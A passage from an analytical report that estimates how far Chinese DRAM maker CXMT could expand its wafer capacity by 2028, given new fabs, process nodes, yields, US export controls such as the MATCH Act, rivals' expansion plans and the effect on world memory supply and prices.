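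The same sources described the Hefei and Beijing fabs as already full in early 2026. But Cao told investors in November that utilization at all three had been steadily improving. Both could be true if CXMT kept adding machines during the year and needed time to bring them into full use.

The Shanghai site matters most for 2028. KrASIA reported that CXMT planned to install machines there from around the second half of 2026 and to make DRAM for servers, computers and cars, along with some HBM. The planned size is unclear. If KrASIA's "two to three times" Hefei means both existing Hefei fabs, Shanghai would eventually process 400,000 to 600,000 wafers a month and bring the company's total to between 700,000 and 900,000, close to Citrini's forecast of 950,000 for 2030. Nomura lists two Shanghai phases that total only 200,000. The two figures are compatible if Nomura counted just the early phases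 and KrASIA's sources were describing the finished site.

**The new Hefei fab.** Reuters reported that CXMT was building in Hefei as well as Shanghai, but gave no capacity for either site. Reuters' total of more than 600,000 wafers a month implies at least 300,000 from the new projects together. Shilov counts the proposed Beijing fab as CXMT's sixth, which leaves one new fab each for Shanghai and Hefei. The three would then average about 100,000 each, the same as the older fabs. This is only an inference, and the Shanghai site could well be much larger than the other two.

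CXMT would build its second Beijing fab in Yizhuang, next to the existing one. As of August, it had not disclosed the new fab's planned capacity or cost.

TrendForce reports that CXMT was seeking at least 60 million yuan ($8.9 million) from the development zone. This is the only published sum, and it is almost certainly wrong. Shilov and TweakTown repeat it, as does The Standard's *CXMT plans second chip plant in Beijing*, which carries the Reuters text and converts the sum to HK$69.67 million. TrendForce therefore copied Reuters correctly, and any mistake was probably in the Reuters story.

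A contribution of $8.9 million would cover less than a thousandth of a $10 billion fab and would matter little to a company that earned about 600 million yuan a day in the third quarter. "Million" may be a mistake for "billion", since 60 billion yuan (about $8.9 billion) would nearly pay for a whole fab. The figure could also be 6 billion yuan, because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿) and translators sometimes misplace a zero. The sum is best treated as unknown until Reuters or CXMT corrects the figure.

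### How a fab reaches full output

Builders start with the shell, which stands on heavy foundations because tiny vibrations can blur the patterns that the machines print on a wafer. Inside it, they fit out the cleanroom with air filters, ultra-pure water, gas lines and a very steady power supply. The shell and cleanroom usually take about two years to build.

The maker then installs hundreds of machines and tests each one. It needs only enough machines for a first production line and can add more later.

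The next step is qualification, in which engineers run trial wafers through the whole process and adjust it until the chips work as well as those from an established fab. A DRAM wafer takes roughly three months to go through all its steps, so engineers may wait that long to learn whether an early change helped. Large customers also want to test samples before they order.

The last stage is the ramp, in which the chipmaker installs more machines in batches and raises output. CXMT said in its listing announcement that it expects its rivals' new lines to take several years to complete installation, process tuning and ramp-up. It has no obvious reason to expect its own lines to be much quicker.

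YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory (the chips that store files when the power is off), is a point of comparison for CXMT. Reuters reported in April 2026 that YMTC plans three new fabs, each making 100,000 wafers a month. A summary of that story, Particle News' *Sources say YMTC plans two more chip fabs*, adds that the first should start in late 2026 and reach 50,000 wafers a month by 2027. This suggests that a new fab's monthly output would rise by about 50,000 wafers in a year.

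CXMT's own record looks similar. If nearly all the capacity it added in 2024 and 2025 came from its two newer fabs, each one's monthly capacity grew by about 45,000 wafers a year.

### What could be running by the end of 2028

These timings allow a rough estimate for each site, assuming that a new fab takes nine months from its first machines to its first regular output and then adds 50,000 wafers a month each year. Two further assumptions are that the three older fabs stay at 350,000 after 2026 and that Shanghai opens two phases of 100,000 each at the same time.

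CXMT already has a building in Shanghai for its machines, so projected output there depends on when it began installing them. If installation began in July 2026, production would start in April 2027 and reach 175,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. If it began at the end of December, production would start in October 2027 and reach only 125,000 by the same date.

The other two sites can add to CXMT's output by the end of 2028 only if they are built quickly. Assuming CXMT broke ground on the new Hefei fab in mid-2026 and can finish the shell and cleanroom in 12 months, half the usual time, production could begin in April 2028 and reach about 38,000 wafers a month that December. On the usual two-year schedule, production would start in spring 2029, after the forecast ends. The second Beijing fab would add very little even if CXMT began building in January 2027 and finished the cleanroom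 in a year, because regular production would not begin until October 2028.

| Wafers a month, end of 2028 | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Three existing fabs | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Shanghai, two phases | 175,000 | 125,000 |
| New Hefei fab | 38,000 | 0 |
| Second Beijing fab | 13,000 | 0 |
| Total | About 575,000 | 475,000 |

Even the fast case falls slightly short of 600,000. It is about 80% above the 2026 figure of 320,000, which could loosely be called nearly double. The slow case is about 50% above the 2026 figure, close to the lower end of Counterpoint's schedule. CXMT would reach Nomura's 550,000 only if most things went well.

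The estimate could be too low. CXMT could fit more machines into its older fabs, or open more than two phases in Shanghai at once. It could also plausibly build a cleanroom in 12 months, since TweakTown attributes its recent growth partly to rapid construction.

The estimate could also easily be too high. The ramp rate assumes that CXMT can get the machines it wants, which depends on export controls. Shilov estimates that going from three fabs to six or more would also take thousands of experienced engineers, and notes that a maker can share staff and know-how between neighbouring fabs. The second Beijing fab would have that advantage, and the new Hefei fab should benefit from CXMT's home base in the city. But CXMT has no established wafer fab in Shanghai, which supplies most of the growth in both cases.

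## Evidence on chipmaking tools, yields and export controls

CXMT has the money for its new fabs but is less certain to get the machines for them. Its most important lithography machines come from abroad, and the US Congress is close to cutting off the supply. Even a fully equipped CXMT fab may produce less memory per wafer than a rival's.

### How far CXMT's nodes trail

DRAM makers call their recent process nodes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. CXMT numbers its generations instead, and Wang and colleagues treat the fourth, G4, as equivalent to 1z and the fifth, G5, as equivalent to 1a. In June 2026 they expected most of CXMT's output that year to come from G4. SK Hynix developed its latest phone memory on 1c, according to TrendForce, so G4 is three nodes behind it and G5 is two.

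TechInsights measured G4 by taking apart a 32-gigabyte memory kit. In early 2025, Li's *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development* reported that each 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in the kit measured 66.99 square millimetres. About 970 chips of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, allowing for the curved edge, so a G4 wafer with no defective chips would hold just under 2 terabytes.

CXMT announced in September 2026 that G5 had entered mass production. The first products are two 24-gigabit LPDDR5X chips for mid-range and high-end phones, according to Patrizio (2026), in *New memory player CXMT begins mass production of DRAM platform*. CXMT claims that G5 fits at least 50% more chips on a wafer than G4. The claim likely compares chips of equal capacity, which would mean about 1,450 16-gigabit chips per wafer. The new chips also hold 50% more than their predecessors, so if the claim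 compared those two products, a G5 wafer would hold 2.25 times as much memory, an implausibly large gain for one node.

The timing is good evidence of technical progress. In early 2025, Li reported that CXMT planned to start mass production on a 15 nm node in late 2026. If that node is G5, as seems likely, CXMT kept to its schedule despite export controls.

Morgan Stanley's forecast for CXMT already depends on better nodes. The bank expects CXMT's bit shipments to grow 40% a year between 2025 and 2028, Chen reports, reaching about 2.7 times their 2025 level. The bank expects capacity to reach 500,000 wafers a month, only about double the 2025 average. CXMT would therefore have to get roughly a third more memory from each wafer.

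CXMT's technology would still be behind in 2030 even if the company grew as fast as Citrini expects. Citrini forecasts 950,000 wafers a month, with 400,000 on the 1a node, 400,000 on 1b and 150,000 on 1c, according to Tom's Hardware. More than two-fifths of CXMT's wafers would then be on a node equivalent to the one it introduced in 2026.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

A simple formula gives the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense pattern:

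line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and engineers can reduce the factor k to about 0.3. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. With a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, they can print lines of about 43 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines of about 12 nm.

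G4's finest features, at around 16 nm, are too small for CXMT to print directly. In one workaround, the fab prints a row of ridges, coats them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on their sides. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls from each as the template for two lines. Doing this twice turns one 43 nm line into four of about 11 nm. For less regular patterns, the fab splits the design between several masks, then prints and etches each part in turn.

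All this takes extra deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, and each exposure must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Small losses add up, so if a new node needs 30 more steps and each ruins 0.2% of the chips, about 6% fewer chips survive.

Extra exposures also take up time on the lithography machines. If a new node needed 30 exposures per wafer instead of 25, a fab with the same machines would process 17% fewer wafers. If the node fitted 50% more chips on each wafer, the fab's chip output would rise by only 25%. These exposure counts are illustrative, but when lithography machines are scarce, CXMT does face a trade-off between processing more wafers and fitting more memory on each one.

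G5 is still feasible with DUV. Wang and colleagues point out that Micron made its 1a node without EUV, but they expect CXMT to find G5 harder to design and produce than G4.

### What is known about yields

CXMT does not publish its yields. In the latest outside estimate, from June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought that G4's yield had improved but was probably still below 85% to 90%, the normal range for a mature 1z process. They inferred this from CXMT's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025.

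Margins are a weak guide to yield because they also depend on prices. CXMT's gross margin rose from −113% in 2023 to −4.7% in 2024 and 37.8% in 2025, while DRAM prices swung widely. The 2025 figure was about two percentage points below Samsung's and Micron's.

Wang and colleagues also estimate that DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more per bit than it costs the three largest makers. If wafers cost the same to process everywhere, this would mean that a CXMT wafer has about 23% fewer working bits than theirs. CXMT's older nodes could account for most of that difference, so the estimate does not show that its yields are poor.

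No one has published a yield for G5. New nodes usually start with low yields, but G5 doesn't need to match G4's yield to produce more memory per wafer. If it really fits 50% more chips on a wafer, its yield only has to be more than two-thirds of G4's. If G4's yield were 80%, for example, G5 would break even at about 53%, before counting the cost of extra steps.

CXMT announced mass production of its newest phone memory, LPDDR6, for Xiaomi's 18 Fold, a folding phone due in September 2026. The Investor, a Korean business site, noted that neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had yet announced a phone that would use its own LPDDR6. But a Korean industry official told the site that Xiaomi's reported target of only 200,000 to 300,000 phones suggested CXMT's capacity and yields could be lower than the announcement implied.

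The official has a point. If each phone has 16 gigabytes, 300,000 phones need 2.4 million 16-gigabit chips. Assuming the chips are about the size of G4's DDR5 chips, CXMT could make them all from about 8,000 wafers, less than 3% of one month's capacity, even if only 30% of the chips worked. The launch shows that CXMT can make working LPDDR6, but not that it can do so in bulk. According to TrendForce's account, CXMT had disclosed neither yields nor volumes.

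CXMT is still behind in server memory. Its largest DDR5 chips hold 24 gigabits, while its three rivals have reached 32, according to Flanders-China's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production*.

### The controls already in force

The current US controls on chipmaking tools date from October 2022. They cover tools for advanced fabs, including those that make DRAM below 18 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. G4, at 16 nm, appears to fall within that category. The Commerce Department can tighten or relax the rules without asking Congress. It also keeps an Entity List of companies that face extra restrictions. Tom's Hardware names Huawei, the contract chipmaker SMIC and YMTC as companies on the list, but not CXMT.

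The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own export controls in 2023 and 2024, but the Dutch company ASML still sells immersion DUV machines in China. TrendForce explains that Chinese companies have also been able to buy tools for fabs that make older chips and then put them to different uses within the same corporate group.

TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) linked CXMT's difficulties to US rules issued in January 2025, yet analysts' estimates imply that the company expanded by about 40% that year. It might have grown faster without the rules, and it may have been using machines it had bought earlier. Still, this growth is a reason to be cautious about predictions that new controls will halt its expansion.

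### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would put much stricter controls into law. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April with bipartisan support. It would ban sales of certain essential tools to anyone in China. It would also impose wider restrictions on every fab run by CXMT, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC, Hua Hong or their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. These restrictions should cover the Hefei and Beijing subsidiaries that CXMT controls without owning a majority.

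The US government would have 150 days to persuade its allies to adopt matching controls. If they refused, it would claim authority over their tools on the grounds that these contain American technology, however little. The sponsors have softened some of the terms since April:

| Provision | As introduced in April 2026 | Latest terms reported |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | No sales to China | Kept |
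| Cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures | No sales to China | Nationwide ban dropped |
| Other tools and parts for CXMT's fabs | Licences refused | CXMT still named |
| Servicing of machines in CXMT's fabs | Licences refused | US permission needed |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus one extension of up to 90 | 150 days |
| Duration | Five years | No change reported |

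As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not yet law but had a good chance of passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved more than 20 export-control bills in April, according to The Next Web. In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

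*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, and that the defence bill's text was expected within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 it left out another chip-export measure that Nvidia had lobbied against.

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, and members of parliament have backed the government, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

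Citrini thinks that if the law works as planned, Chinese DRAM makers will not be able to expand for the next couple of years. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports that the law could delay both technical upgrades and new capacity at China's memory makers. TrendForce points out that controls would apply throughout a machine's working life. If Washington refused to allow servicing, CXMT could also lose output at its existing fabs, because other firms may struggle to replace the original maker's software and settings.

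The bill's deadlines could leave CXMT well short of doubling its output by 2028. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. This estimate assumes that CXMT can buy machines until then but has no stockpile, and that each machine takes nine months to contribute to output, as in the earlier site estimates. Shanghai would then stop growing between the end of February and the end of May 2028. With the start dates and growth rate from those earlier estimates, the site would reach only about 40,000 to 115,000 wafers a month. Adding 350,000 from the older fabs would give CXMT 390,000 to 465,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, up to about 45% more than in 2026.

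A stockpile would raise that figure. The bill's waiver provision acknowledges that Chinese companies could use an extension to buy more machines, and CXMT has had since April to prepare. But ASML and its Japanese competitors cannot quickly build more immersion machines, according to Tom's Hardware, so CXMT may not get all it wants before the deadline.

### Chinese-built machines

CXMT is testing more Chinese equipment, and *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026) reported in September that the company was speeding up this work. Each new tool, like a new production line, needs months of trial wafers.

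Chinese companies already sell etching tools. Chen reports that one of the largest, AMEC, has booked record orders. These tools help CXMT more than they would help a company with EUV, because making fine lines with DUV requires much more etching.

Lithography tools are much harder to replace. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has an immersion DUV machine, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that any fab was using it in production. Citrini forecasts that SMEE will start volume production in late 2026 or early 2027, and that a second Chinese company, SiCarrier, will have a production-ready machine in 2028. Citrini expects lithography to stop limiting Chinese DRAM after that. Tom's Hardware thinks this is too optimistic because neither company has delivered a commercial immersion machine. It doesn't expect their tools to produce much DRAM before the early 2030s.

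All of these dates are forecasts. The Tom's Hardware forecast seems more realistic for CXMT, because toolmakers must first build the machines in quantity and DRAM engineers must then learn to get good yields from them. If imports ended in mid-2027, CXMT would face a gap of about a year on Citrini's dates, or at least three years, including all of 2028, on Tom's Hardware's.

ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's own toolmakers. ASML has an interest in saying this because it would lose sales under a ban, but the argument is reasonable. CXMT has little incentive to risk its yields on an unproven Chinese scanner while it can still buy one from ASML. However, any faster progress by Chinese toolmakers would probably come too late for CXMT to meet the 2028 forecast.

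### Could the controls put CXMT ahead?

Neil Shah, research vice-president at Counterpoint Research, thinks export controls could help CXMT overtake its rivals by forcing it to adopt new designs first. He thinks the established makers will probably delay adopting them to protect the returns on equipment they already own.

The first design is the vertical channel transistor. Engineers measure a memory cell in terms of F, the width of its smallest feature. Today's cells take up 2F by 3F, or 6F². The new transistor stands upright, with a wire underneath and the capacitor on top, so the cell needs only 2F by 2F, or 4F². This cuts the cell's area by a third and fits 50% more cells into the same space without shrinking F. Part of the lithography problem remains, because the lines have to run closer together in one direction.

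Wafer-on-wafer bonding also saves space. A DRAM chip needs both memory cells and control circuits, which usually share one piece of silicon. With bonding, a fab makes the cells on one wafer and the circuits on another, then joins the wafers so that their metal contacts meet. This makes the chip smaller, but each finished wafer now requires two, so counting both would overstate how much memory the fab makes.

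CXMT says it has validated prototypes of a sixth-generation 4F² design and plans to send customers samples of server memory modules by the end of 2026, Chen reports. YMTC set a Chinese precedent when it unveiled a bonded design for flash memory in 2018, and Samsung has since licensed YMTC's bonding patents.

But CXMT's rivals are working in the same direction. TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) finds that memory makers' presentations at a major chip conference in 2026 pointed towards vertical transistors and bonding across the industry. The gain may also be too small for CXMT to take the lead. 4F² would fit 50% more cells into the same space, which is about the improvement CXMT claims for G5 over G4. That makes it worth roughly one node, and G5 is two nodes behind 1c. CXMT would get closer, but it would pass its rivals only if they made no progress for several years. They could also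 combine 4F² with the finer lines that EUV prints.

The controls could also hold back the new designs. Vertical transistors need very precise etching, and bonding needs specialised machines. The MATCH Act would restrict CXMT's access to foreign tools for both. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told Chen that the remaining gap is "hard to close", but expects Chinese and foreign memory technology to diverge.

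Counterpoint itself doesn't forecast such a leap. It expects CXMT's share of DRAM bits to rise by only two percentage points by 2028, and it is watching for the milestone of a 20% share by 2035. Shah's argument is plausible for the 2030s but offers little support for a near-doubling of output by 2028.

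## How much the new capacity adds to world supply

If CXMT nearly doubles its output by 2028, the world will have about 5% more DRAM that year than if CXMT had stopped growing in 2026. The effect is small because CXMT makes only about 9% of the world's memory bits today and its rivals are expanding too. But the extra memory could make much more than a 5% difference to PC and phone buyers, who compete for whatever data centres don't buy.

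### From wafers to market share

Counterpoint Research expects CXMT's share of the world's DRAM bits to rise from about 9% in 2026 to 11% by 2028, but its share of revenue to be 9% in 2028, the same as in the third quarter of 2026. CXMT would then earn about 18% less per bit than the industry average, whereas today it earns roughly the average. Because the shares are rounded, the discount could be from 10% to 26%. A growing discount makes sense if the other makers sell more HBM4, which costs far more per bit than ordinary memory.

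A share forecast also implies a growth rate for the whole market:

new share = old share × CXMT's bit growth ÷ world bit growth

If CXMT ships 1.9 times as many bits in 2028 as in 2026 and its share rises from 9% to 11%, world shipments must grow to about 1.55 times their 2026 level, or about 25% a year for two years. Counterpoint has not published this calculation, but the growth rate is close to the 24% growth in production that it projected for 2026.

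If the world makes 100 units of memory in 2026, CXMT makes 9 and other companies make 91. In 2028, CXMT makes 17.1 units and the world total is about 155.5. CXMT's additional 8.1 units equal about 8% of 2026 world supply and 15% of the total increase. The other companies add more than 47 units.

The implied growth rate is quite sensitive to rounding. The 9% share could be anywhere from 8.5% to 9.5%, and the 11% share from 10.5% to 11.5%, so world output could grow by 18% to 31% a year. CXMT's own contribution varies much less, between 7.7 and 8.6 units.

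The capacity and share forecasts may also come from different models. Counterpoint took its share figures from a market tracker dated June 2026, four months before the forecast of a near-doubling by 2028 was reported. Counterpoint's own slower schedule puts CXMT at roughly 490,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, about 1.5 times the 2026 level. If each wafer held no more memory than today, CXMT could reach an 11% share only if the world market grew by no more than 12% a year.

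The slower schedule fits much better if CXMT also gets 25% more memory from each wafer, because its bit output would then grow by a factor of 1.9. It could get that 25% by moving half its wafers from G4 to G5, if G5 really fits 50% more chips on a wafer and yields as well as G4. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 40% growth a year gives nearly the same total, a factor of 1.96. CXMT can therefore reach 11% of the world's bits without nearly doubling its wafers by 2028.

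The table below varies both assumptions but keeps the other makers' 2028 output 52% above its 2026 level, the figure implied by the first calculation.

| CXMT's wafers a month in 2028 | Memory per wafer | CXMT's bit growth | Added supply, as a share of 2026 world output | CXMT's share of bits in 2028 | CXMT's part of the world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390,000 | Unchanged | 1.2 times | 2% | 7% | 4% |
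| 490,000 | Unchanged | 1.5 times | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 490,000 | 25% more | 1.9 times | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| About 600,000 | Unchanged | 1.9 times | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| About 600,000 | 25% more | 2.4 times | 12% | 13% | 21% |
| About 600,000 | 50% more | 2.9 times | 17% | 16% | 26% |

The first row is the earlier estimate for a tool ban with no stockpile. CXMT would still make more memory than today, but its share would fall because its rivals would grow faster. The last row requires CXMT to build everything on time and move every wafer to G5 within two years, which is very unlikely.

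All six rows somewhat overstate CXMT's contribution because they treat the wafer figure as the average for all of 2028. If CXMT expanded steadily from 420,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to 600,000 a year later, it would average 510,000 in 2028, only 1.6 times its 2026 level. It would then need about 19% more memory per wafer to ship 1.9 times as many bits as in 2026. Any wafers that CXMT moved to HBM would reduce the total further.

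Even at 11%, CXMT would be below the 15% market share that Counterpoint considers the minimum for long-term survival. MS Hwang, the firm's research director, points to Taiwan's DRAM makers, whose combined share fell below 15% in 2008. They could not pay for their next fabs and ended up with about 3% of the market.

The comparison has limits, because CXMT is now very profitable and has patient state investors. According to *中 CXMT, D램 점유율 10%로 ‘껑충’…삼성·SK 빈틈 파고들었다* (권, 2026), Kwon Seok-joon, a chemical engineering professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said at a seminar in September that makers with high costs and little cash lasted only a few quarters in earlier price wars, but Chinese companies now have plenty of money behind them. If Kwon is right, the established makers can't easily drive CXMT's new capacity out of the market by cutting prices, and the extra supply should last once CXMT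 has built it.

### What the rivals are building

For world supply to grow 25% a year, CXMT's rivals have to raise their combined bit output by about 23% a year. Their building plans are far larger than CXMT's, but many of the new fabs will open too late to help much by 2028.

Samsung planned to spend more than 110 trillion won ($73.3 billion) on chip capacity and research in 2026, 22% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026). That is more than twice the roughly $32 billion CXMT would need to expand from 320,000 to 600,000 wafers a month. Only part of Samsung's budget will add to the supply of standard DRAM, because it also covers research and chips other than memory, and much of it is aimed at overtaking SK Hynix in HBM.

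Samsung is doing much of its construction in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *"China Eyes HBM Too"... How Samsung and SK Can Maintain Their Lead* reports that Samsung is starting early on the second fab at P5, its fifth plant there. TrendForce reports that Samsung also plans to build P5 and a sixth plant, P6, at the same time.

SK Hynix's largest project is in Yongin, where its parent group plans to build four fabs for about 600 trillion won (roughly $400 billion). According to Korean reports cited by TrendForce, SK Hynix intends to start running the first in 2027. If that fab opens in the middle of the year and its monthly capacity grows by 50,000 wafers a year, the rate assumed earlier for CXMT's new fabs, it will reach about 75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. SK Hynix might expand faster because it has more experience than CXMT.

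Samsung and SK Hynix also plan to spend 800 trillion won on four more fabs in southwestern South Korea. The South Korean government wants to double the country's DRAM capacity within five years, according to the report in The Elec that TrendForce cites. The two companies earn about two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue, but SK Hynix makes some of its DRAM in China. If fabs in South Korea make about 55% of the world's DRAM, measured in bits, doubling their capacity would add six times as much memory as doubling CXMT's.

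If Korea achieves this doubling, CXMT will have trouble reaching the 20% share of bits that Counterpoint is watching for in 2035. CXMT aims to triple its capacity by then. If it succeeds while Korea doubles its capacity, other producers add none, and memory per wafer grows at the same rate everywhere, CXMT would have about 16% of the world's bits. It would have to narrow the technology gap considerably to exceed that share.

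Most of the growth in the Korean plan will probably come late in its five years, because fabs that companies have only just announced cannot produce much by 2028. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year. If capacity grew steadily at that rate, Samsung alone, which Citrini puts at 720,000 wafers a month, would add about 108,000 in the first year, slightly more than Counterpoint expects CXMT to add by 2027. If the rivals' wafer capacity instead grew by only 5% a year until 2028, they would need to get 17% more memory from each wafer every year to increase their output by 23% a year. That would be difficult while they are also making more HBM.

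The chipmakers may also have to wait for machines. Taiwan's Economic Daily News, cited by TrendForce, reports that the Korean expansion could ease the memory shortage but would increase competition with TSMC and Intel for chipmaking machines. CXMT needs many of the same kinds of machines and would also face export controls.

Micron doesn't expect supply to catch up with demand soon. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that the company has already committed most of its 2027 supply.

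If the rivals' output grew by only 15% a year, the world would make about 137 units in 2028 instead of 155. CXMT's 17.1 units would then be more than 12% of the total, and CXMT would account for over a fifth of the growth. Its market share would be larger, but buyers would have less memory overall.

### How far the extra supply could lower prices

An extra 5% of memory can lower prices by more than 5%. Buyers who badly need memory don't cut their purchases much when its price rises, so prices have to change a lot to match demand to supply. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%.

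CXMT's expansion adds 8.1 units to the 147.4 that the world would otherwise make in 2028, an increase of about 5.5%. Prices would be about 10% lower than without the expansion if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and about 16% lower if it is 0.3. These elasticities are illustrative, and demand from AI companies could be even less sensitive to price. With the average price in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly four times its level a year before, a 16% cut would still leave it at more than three times that level.

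CXMT could also affect prices by giving buyers another supplier. Chen thinks the growing presence of Chinese memory makers could weaken the bargaining power of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A PC maker that can credibly threaten to switch to CXMT may get a better contract without buying any Chinese chips. But the threat works only if CXMT has memory to spare, which it won't while the shortage lasts.

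### When the shortage might end

The most confident forecasts of a long shortage come from companies that buy or sell memory. In September 2026, Dell Technologies chief executive Michael Dell told investors that supply would "probably" be worse in 2027 (Burke, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*, 2026). In October he told the Wall Street Journal that significant new capacity would arrive only in 2029 or 2030 (凤凰网, *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化*, 2026). TechRadar cited this warning in its October article on CXMT's expansion to explain why consumers should not get excited.

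Dell's operating chief, Jeff Clarke, thinks shortages of memory and hard drives could last five years or more, according to 李 in *戴尔高管：“代理AI”这次不一样，关键组件（主要是内存和HDD）短缺可能持续5年以上*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* that Chen Li-bai, chairman of the Taiwanese memory-module maker Adata, expects another decade of shortage, even with new fabs from Samsung and Micron.

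Research firms are more cautious about dates. TrendForce expects standard DRAM to stay in short supply in 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*. The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea said in July the chip boom would continue for some time.

| Forecaster | Outlook | Demand assumed |
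|---|---|---|
| Michael Dell | Worse in 2027; significant new supply in 2029 or 2030 | AI keeps improving faster than companies can build fabs |
| Jeff Clarke, Dell | Shortage of five years or more | 200 gigawatts of new data centres by 2030 and 87 times as many tokens |
| Micron's chief executive | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | Most of Micron's 2027 supply already committed |
| SK Hynix's chief executive | Shortage until 2030 | No figure reported |
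| Chen Li-bai, Adata | Another decade of shortage | No AI bubble bursts before 2030 |
| TrendForce | Standard DRAM still short in 2027 | Total memory revenue lower than it had forecast |
| Counterpoint | No end date | Buyers care more about securing supply than about price |
| Bank of Korea, July | Boom continues for some time | Heavy investment in AI infrastructure |

Michael Dell's main argument is that memory makers had to plan today's fabs before anyone knew how much memory reasoning models and agents would need. A new memory fab takes about four years, and AI advanced from basic chatbots to these systems in less time. His company has about $95 billion of AI server orders that it has yet to deliver, and memory supply is delaying them.

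A large backlog can overstate demand, because customers sometimes order the same goods from several suppliers during a shortage and cancel the extras later. Dell said it watches for this, and for equipment that customers leave unused, and sees no sign of either. That is useful evidence about Dell's customers, but double ordering may still be happening elsewhere in the industry.

Clarke expects AI systems to generate 87 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that they process, in 2030 as they do now. An AI agent uses far more tokens per task than a chatbot does. Clarke distinguishes this growth from the surge in PC sales during the pandemic, when people bought machines early and demand then fell back. Clarke thinks demand should keep growing this time because agents let companies get more work done without hiring. If so, this shortage would last longer than past supply squeezes, which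 usually lasted two to four quarters, according to Morgan Stanley.

Memory demand won't necessarily rise 87-fold along with tokens. Dell expects the world's data-centre computing power to grow only about fivefold by 2030, so it assumes each unit of computing will produce many more tokens. Shipments of conventional servers are still falling, partly because one new Dell server can replace up to 13 from a few generations ago. Clarke expects shipments to recover as AI agents need more CPUs.

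Fivefold growth in computing power over five years is about 38% a year, well above the 25% annual growth in world memory supply that Counterpoint's shares imply. If world supply in 2026 is 100 units, servers take 62.5 of them, based on the middle of the range that TrendForce's Wang Yuqi gave in July. If their needs grow in line with computing power, servers would take about 119 of the 155.5 units supplied in 2028. That would leave 36.5 for PCs, phones and everything else, slightly less than the 37.5 they get now.

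Without CXMT's expansion, the same calculation leaves about 28 units, a drop of roughly a quarter. CXMT's extra 8.1 units are small relative to the whole market but equal to more than a fifth of the memory that goes into products other than servers today. On these assumptions, the expansion would prevent a much worse shortage for consumers without giving them more memory than they have now. The result depends heavily on whether memory grows in step with computing power, and Wang's server share may be a share of revenue rather than bits.

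The executives also have reasons to talk up the shortage. Micron and SK Hynix can get better terms from customers who expect years of scarcity, and Dell sells more servers if its customers order early. But the companies are acting on their forecasts. Dell has signed long-term supply agreements, and SK Hynix is spending heavily on fabs that would lose money in a glut.

TrendForce has less at stake, and its outlook is more mixed. It lowered its forecast for total memory revenue in 2027 and said flash memory could face a glut. 김 dates this outlook to 25 November of last year, but probably meant last month. TrendForce's warning about flash makes its forecast of a continued DRAM shortage more credible, but that forecast covers only 2027.

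Choi Jeong-gu, a senior analyst at Counterpoint, said in November that AI had turned memory from a commodity into a scarce resource, according to 박. This explains why buyers keep paying but doesn't indicate when they will stop.

In a report on 26 November, the Bank of Korea modelled an early end to the boom, in which AI investment slows, financing becomes harder to get and Chinese makers expand supply, all at once. In that scenario, memory prices would be 15% below the bank's baseline forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028, according to *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (홍, 2026).

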